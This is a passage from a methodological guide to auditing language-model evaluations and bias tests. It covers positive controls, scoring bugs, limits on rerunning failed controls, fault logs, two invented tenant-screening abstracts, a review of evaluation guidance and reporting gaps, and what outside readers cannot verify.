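While repairing their label fault, Li and colleagues introduced another fault. They had changed the scoring of ToxiGen, a benchmark on recognising toxic text, to compare the probabilities the model gave to two answers. Their program retrieved only the 50 most likely next tokens, and for most questions neither answer was among them. The program then treated both answers as impossible and defaulted to the more common one. As a result, edits to format and wording had an effect of exactly zero, which made the benchmark look perfectly stable.

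The researchers noticed only when they looked at the probabilities themselves. An effect of exactly zero should always make an auditor suspicious, because real models are rarely that consistent. After any repair, she should repeat the six questions from the start and write a small test that fails on the old code and passes on the new.

The repaired audit changed the verdict on seven of the ten pairs of model and benchmark. Three of the ten were ineligible because the edits didn't suit the scoring, three relied on unvalidated scorers, two failed a numerical check and two counted as exploratory. No pair could have reached a confirmatory verdict, whatever its results, because Li and colleagues required six conditions for it, two of which were still only proposals.

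A scoring fault could also explain the two exploratory results. Both concern TruthfulQA, where the models initially answered about half the questions correctly. After the edits that reversed the questions, every right answer became wrong and every wrong answer became right in both models. A program that reversed the answer key while the models kept giving the same answers would produce the same pattern. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't rule out a scoring fault.

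### When to run the control again

Once the auditor has repaired a fault, she has to run the control again. But if she may repeat it whenever it fails, even a broken procedure will eventually pass. If a control has a 20% chance of passing by luck, the chance that it passes at least once in three independent tries is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

or about 49%. Partial faults make this worse. A procedure that halves every effect passes the significance test for the certificate 36% of the time at 515 applications per arm, and at least once in three tries 74% of the time.

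Leaving out the failed tries can badly mislead a reader. Suppose the reader gives the procedure a 50% chance of working, and a working procedure passes 90% of the time. If the auditor changes nothing between tries, the reader should update as follows.

| What happened | Chance that the procedure works |
|---|---|
| Passed on the only try | 82% |
| Failed once, then passed | 36% |
| Failed twice, then passed | 7% |

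If an auditor reports only the final pass, a reader will put the chance that the procedure works at 82%, when it should be 7%. A repeat does much less harm when the pass mark is stricter. If a broken procedure passes only 2.5% of the time, there is still a 79% chance that the procedure works after one failure followed by a pass. An auditor can therefore reasonably register one repeat to allow for bad luck, as long as the pass mark is strict.

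Any further repeat requires the researcher to demonstrate a specific fault with evidence other than the failed control. The fault could be a missing certificate, a cut-off answer, a misread decision or a bug in the scoring program. A general claim that the endpoint was unusually unstable that day is not enough. One of Zhu and Zhang's five further days was less stable than the others, but nothing they recorded could have identified it beforehand. Replacing the outcome measure or the known effect goes beyond a repair and needs a new registration.

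Two rounds of repairing and rerunning are a sensible limit. If the control still fails after that, the auditor evidently doesn't understand her procedure well enough, and the audit is inconclusive.

In each repaired run, she changes only the faulty part and keeps the pass mark, the sample size, the model version and the rest of the analysis the same. She uses new applications because she may have fitted the repair to the old ones. She also runs the negative control and the name comparison through the repaired procedure.

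Zhu and Zhang followed a similar rule. Their plan ruled out repeating requests until the rankings agreed, taking a majority vote afterwards, or dropping results that didn't fit. They did repeat one day of testing because two copies of their program had written to the same folder, leaving some requests with conflicting answers. They kept the spoiled data but left it out of the analysis, and they disclosed what had happened. They also published another failure, in which a required setting was missing from the requests and all 100 answers were unusable.

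Li and colleagues recommend publishing a log of every fault. Each entry gives the fault's name and type, when and how someone found it, which results it affected, what a reader would have seen, whether it was there from the start or a repair introduced it, the fix and its test, the main result before and after, and whether any problem remains. For the screening audit, an entry might read: "On 3 November, we counted the recorded reasons why answers ended and found that 41% of answers in the certificate group hit the 300-token limit, against 6% in the other group. The fault was in the original settings. We raised the limit to 1,000 tokens and added a test for cut-off answers. The measured certificate effect was 1 point before the repair and 9 points on new applications afterwards. No cut-off answers remain."

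## Checking a finished audit

Most people who rely on an audit took no part in it. They have the published report and perhaps a registration and some data, but often can't access the model. Seven questions can help them decide how much weight to give a null result.

| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| Was there a positive control? | A named known effect and its measured size, not just a statement that the auditor "validated" the software |
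| Did the control use the audit's own path? | The same template, settings, parser and analysis for both, and logged inputs that contain the audited change |
| Was its effect comparable in size? | The control's effect beside the smallest effect of interest, in the same units |
| Did it meet a pass mark set beforehand? | The number in the registration, and the control's interval |
| Does the registration predate the data? | The registry's date and the date of the first query in the logs |
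| Do the conclusions match its wording? | The registered interpretation criteria beside the title and abstract |
| Are deviations and failed runs reported? | A dated list of changes, and as many controls and queries as the plan promised |

The control comes first because registration can't fix an audit that can't detect anything. The last question is the hardest to answer, because an unreported run may leave no trace. If the plan lists three controls and the report describes two, the reader should ask about the third. Other reasons to ask are a smaller sample than planned, gaps in the numbering of the log files, or several similar plans from the same team in a registry.

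### Two abstracts that report no evidence of bias

Both of these abstracts are invented. The first describes an audit with a control and a large sample:

> We tested whether a model that screens rental applications (version tenant-2026-07-20) approves applicants with Black-sounding and White-sounding names at different rates. We registered our plan on 3 August 2026 and sent 6,000 applications per group through the landlords' own portal from 10 to 14 August. The logged inputs contained every name. Approval rates were 59.8% and 60.2%, a gap of 0.4 points (90% interval −1.1 to 1.9, registered bounds ±3). In a positive control of the same size, we added an eviction record to one application in ten. Approvals fell by 5.8 points (95% interval 4.0 to 7.6, registered floor 3). We did not change the plan, and we report every run. We found no evidence of bias.

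The second is shorter:

> We tested whether AI discriminates when it screens rental applications. We gave a leading language model 300 applications with Black-sounding names and 300 with White-sounding names. It approved 58% of the first group and 62% of the second, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.32). We found no evidence of bias. Our results suggest that AI can screen tenants fairly.

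The first audit does well on all seven questions, if the full report supports the abstract. Its control is also cleverly designed. If the landlords' rules tell the model to reject anyone with an eviction record, adding one to a tenth of the applications should lower the 60% approval rate by a tenth, or 6 points. The edit is obvious, but it affects so few applications that the expected overall effect is only twice the smallest gap of interest.

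The control's interval is more informative than whether the control passed. Its lower end, 4 points, is two-thirds of the expected 6, so the procedure may have understated every effect by up to a third. If it understated them by a full third, the largest gap in the name comparison's interval rises from 1.9 points to 1.9 × 1.5 = 2.85, which is still within the bounds. If the control's interval had only just cleared the 3-point floor, the gap could have been as large as 3.8 points.

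Two weaknesses remain. The abstract mentions no negative control, and it doesn't say whether people recognise the names as Black or White. With those caveats, the strongest conclusion the first audit supports is:

"For applications like these, this version of the model approved people with these Black-sounding and White-sounding names at rates within 3 points of each other."

A conclusion that any gap is below a stated size is more specific than "no evidence of bias", and more informative because it rules out larger gaps. It doesn't cover kinds of bias the audit didn't test, such as bias against disabled applicants.

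The second audit fails at the first question. The abstract mentions no control, registration or model version. It also gives no interval, but a reader can calculate one from the approval rates. The standard error is about 4 points, so the 90% interval for the gap runs from −2.6 to 10.6. Even if the software worked perfectly, the audit had about an 11% chance of detecting a 3-point gap. Its null result would lower a prior probability of 50% for such a gap to 48%.

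The measured gap is also ten times as large as in the first audit, although both abstracts contain the same sentence about bias. The strongest conclusion the second audit supports is:

"In one test with 300 applications per group, a language model's approval rate was 4 percentage points lower for applicants with Black-sounding names. The test was too small, and its procedure too uncertain, to show whether the model treats the groups differently."

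In the six-cell table of verdicts, this result is at best inconclusive, with too wide an interval. The claim that AI can screen tenants fairly has no support.

### What the guidance requires

No major guidance document would have required the second auditor to run a positive control. *Best Practice* comes closest to the approach described here. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, published it in 2026. The document's glossary calls preregistration best practice and defines it as approving the experiments and draft reports before the evaluators gain access to the model. Under the guidance in the main text, evaluators should specify their purpose in advance, tune prompts on questions that are not in the final test, and record the settings they tried and discarded.

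The network also wants evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample, and to check early results against published scores for the same model. The second check resembles a positive control that repeats a published effect. But matching a published score on a mathematics test wouldn't show that the model had received the names used in a bias audit.

The document concentrates on tests of what models can do. It leaves out tests of how models tend to behave, which would include most bias audits. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, so an auditor could follow the whole document and still have no rule for what a null result means.

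In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft called NIST AI 800-2 and invited comments until 31 March 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science draws on the draft when it advises evaluators to keep results comparable, test under realistic conditions and control costs. It also refers them to the draft for more detail on setting objectives. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft's practices are voluntary, so the draft doesn't require anyone to include a positive control.

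Two other documents deal mainly with disclosure. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is the Canadian AI safety institute's contribution to a series by members of that international network. It recommends that evaluators publish the purpose of the test, the method and the reasons for choosing it, the model's version and settings, confidence intervals, limitations and conflicts of interest. It also suggests keeping some test questions private and comparing a model's performance on the private and public questions, which is a useful way to check whether the public ones leaked into its training. The post does not require preregistration or a positive control.

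The other document is the checklist in *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It covers who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who paid them and who reviewed the work. Auditors also have to explain how to interpret the scores and what different levels of performance indicate, but they don't have to say whether they decided this before seeing the results. The checklist has no question about pre-registration or positive controls.

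Staufer and colleagues also reviewed 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025. Only 7 stated what access or resources the evaluators had, and only 3 gave any details of the evaluators' selection, contracts or conflicts of interest. Those details mostly concerned people hired to provide a human comparison, not the evaluators.

The review scored how thoroughly each report disclosed these things, not how well the evaluators did the work. A report that stated and justified a lack of outside review could get full marks for that item. If the second tenant-screening auditor completed the whole checklist, readers would know much more about her audit but still not whether it could detect bias. Adding the question "What known effect did your procedure detect, and how large was it?" would fix this.

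### Missing settings in published evaluations

Many published evaluations don't disclose enough for a reader to repeat them. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that tested named language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They obtained the full text of 4,766 and used a language model to record which settings each paper disclosed.

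| Information | Share of full texts that disclosed it, where applicable |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model could use tools, such as web search | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.18% (36 of 3,052) |

Reasoning mode lets a model work through a problem at length before answering, which can change its answers a lot. A test repeated with reasoning mode on is a different test if the original researchers had it off. A name like "ChatGPT" doesn't identify the model without a date. If the original paper omits these details and a repeat gives a different result, nobody can tell whether the original researchers made a mistake or the repeat tested something else.

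The 1.18% figure reflects a slightly harsh standard, because a paper that omits a single setting counts as a failure. The full texts are also not a random sample, since the researchers could use only papers with an accessible PDF. They added this analysis after registering their study. Reporting seems to be improving, as complete disclosure rose from 0.60% of papers in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026. Reporting is better in leading medical journals. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a review by Ko and colleagues of 159 papers in these journals, in which 96.9% gave the model version. But only 50.9% gave the date of the queries and 49.1% the exact prompt, though both are essential.

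Missing dates also weakened *Frontier Lag*. It mainly estimated how far the tested models lagged behind the best model available at the time, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. When a paper gave no evaluation date, *Frontier Lag* assumed that the evaluation took place 180 days before publication. This gave a median lag of 10.45 points, compared with the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Assuming no delay raised the median to 14.84, and assuming a year lowered it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a known date and a usable score, the median was 3.52. Those papers may have used better models than the rest, but the main estimate still depends heavily on the assumed delay.

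The last sentence of the second tenant-screening abstract draws a conclusion about AI in general instead of the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) do the same.

Gringras and Salahshoor mostly set a good example in reporting deviations. They disclose that they replaced the language model they had registered for extracting data with a cheaper one, and that they skipped several planned analyses. They also admit to missing a registered stopping point, which required two people to agree on which model each paper mainly tested, with a kappa of at least 0.80. The check gave 0.896 at the time, but the real figure was 0.681, so the researchers should have stopped and revised their coding rules before continuing. This error bears directly on the estimate of the lag, which depends on identifying the right model. However, the register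 of smaller deviations and the underlying data are available only on request.

### What an outsider cannot verify

Even when an auditor discloses everything, outsiders may have to take parts of the audit on trust. Suppose the company behind the tenant-screening model gave the first auditor access for a week and offers it to nobody else. If she publishes the inputs and answers, anyone can rerun her parser, recalculate the gap and try a different rule for unreadable answers. They can also run her code on an openly available model to check that it works there. But they can't confirm that the published answers came from the company's model, or that landlords were using the same version and instructions as she was. Her logs include a version name, but that is only the label the company's system returned.

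Evaluators can reasonably keep some details secret. The AAIMES Network post advises them not to publish test questions that could end up in a model's training data, or techniques that would help people misuse a model. It suggests sharing these details with trusted bodies such as government institutes, which could check the work for everyone else. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that their checklist can't guarantee honest answers, and note that other fields rely on formal scrutiny and occasional legal action.

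When a company changes its model, a repeat of the audit may no longer test the original result. If someone runs the tenant-screening audit again in December and finds a 4-point gap, only a test of the August version could show whether the first audit was wrong or the model has changed. Auditors can at least state which changes would make their findings outdated, such as new training or a new use for the model. None of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues reviewed included such a statement.

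Once the company retires the August version, nobody can collect new answers from it. Outsiders can still look for mistakes in the parsing and analysis if the auditor kept every input and answer, but if she kept only the averages, they can check little more than her arithmetic.

A second auditor can check for false records by repeating a random sample of the queries while the model is still available, but the sample needs to be large. Someone could hide a 3-point gap by changing only 180 of the 6,000 decisions in one group. If the model gives a different decision on 5% of identical requests, repeating 100 queries from that group should produce about 5 mismatches with honest records and about 8 with altered ones, which is too close to tell apart. The second auditor would have to repeat about 800 queries for a 90% chance of noticing the difference.
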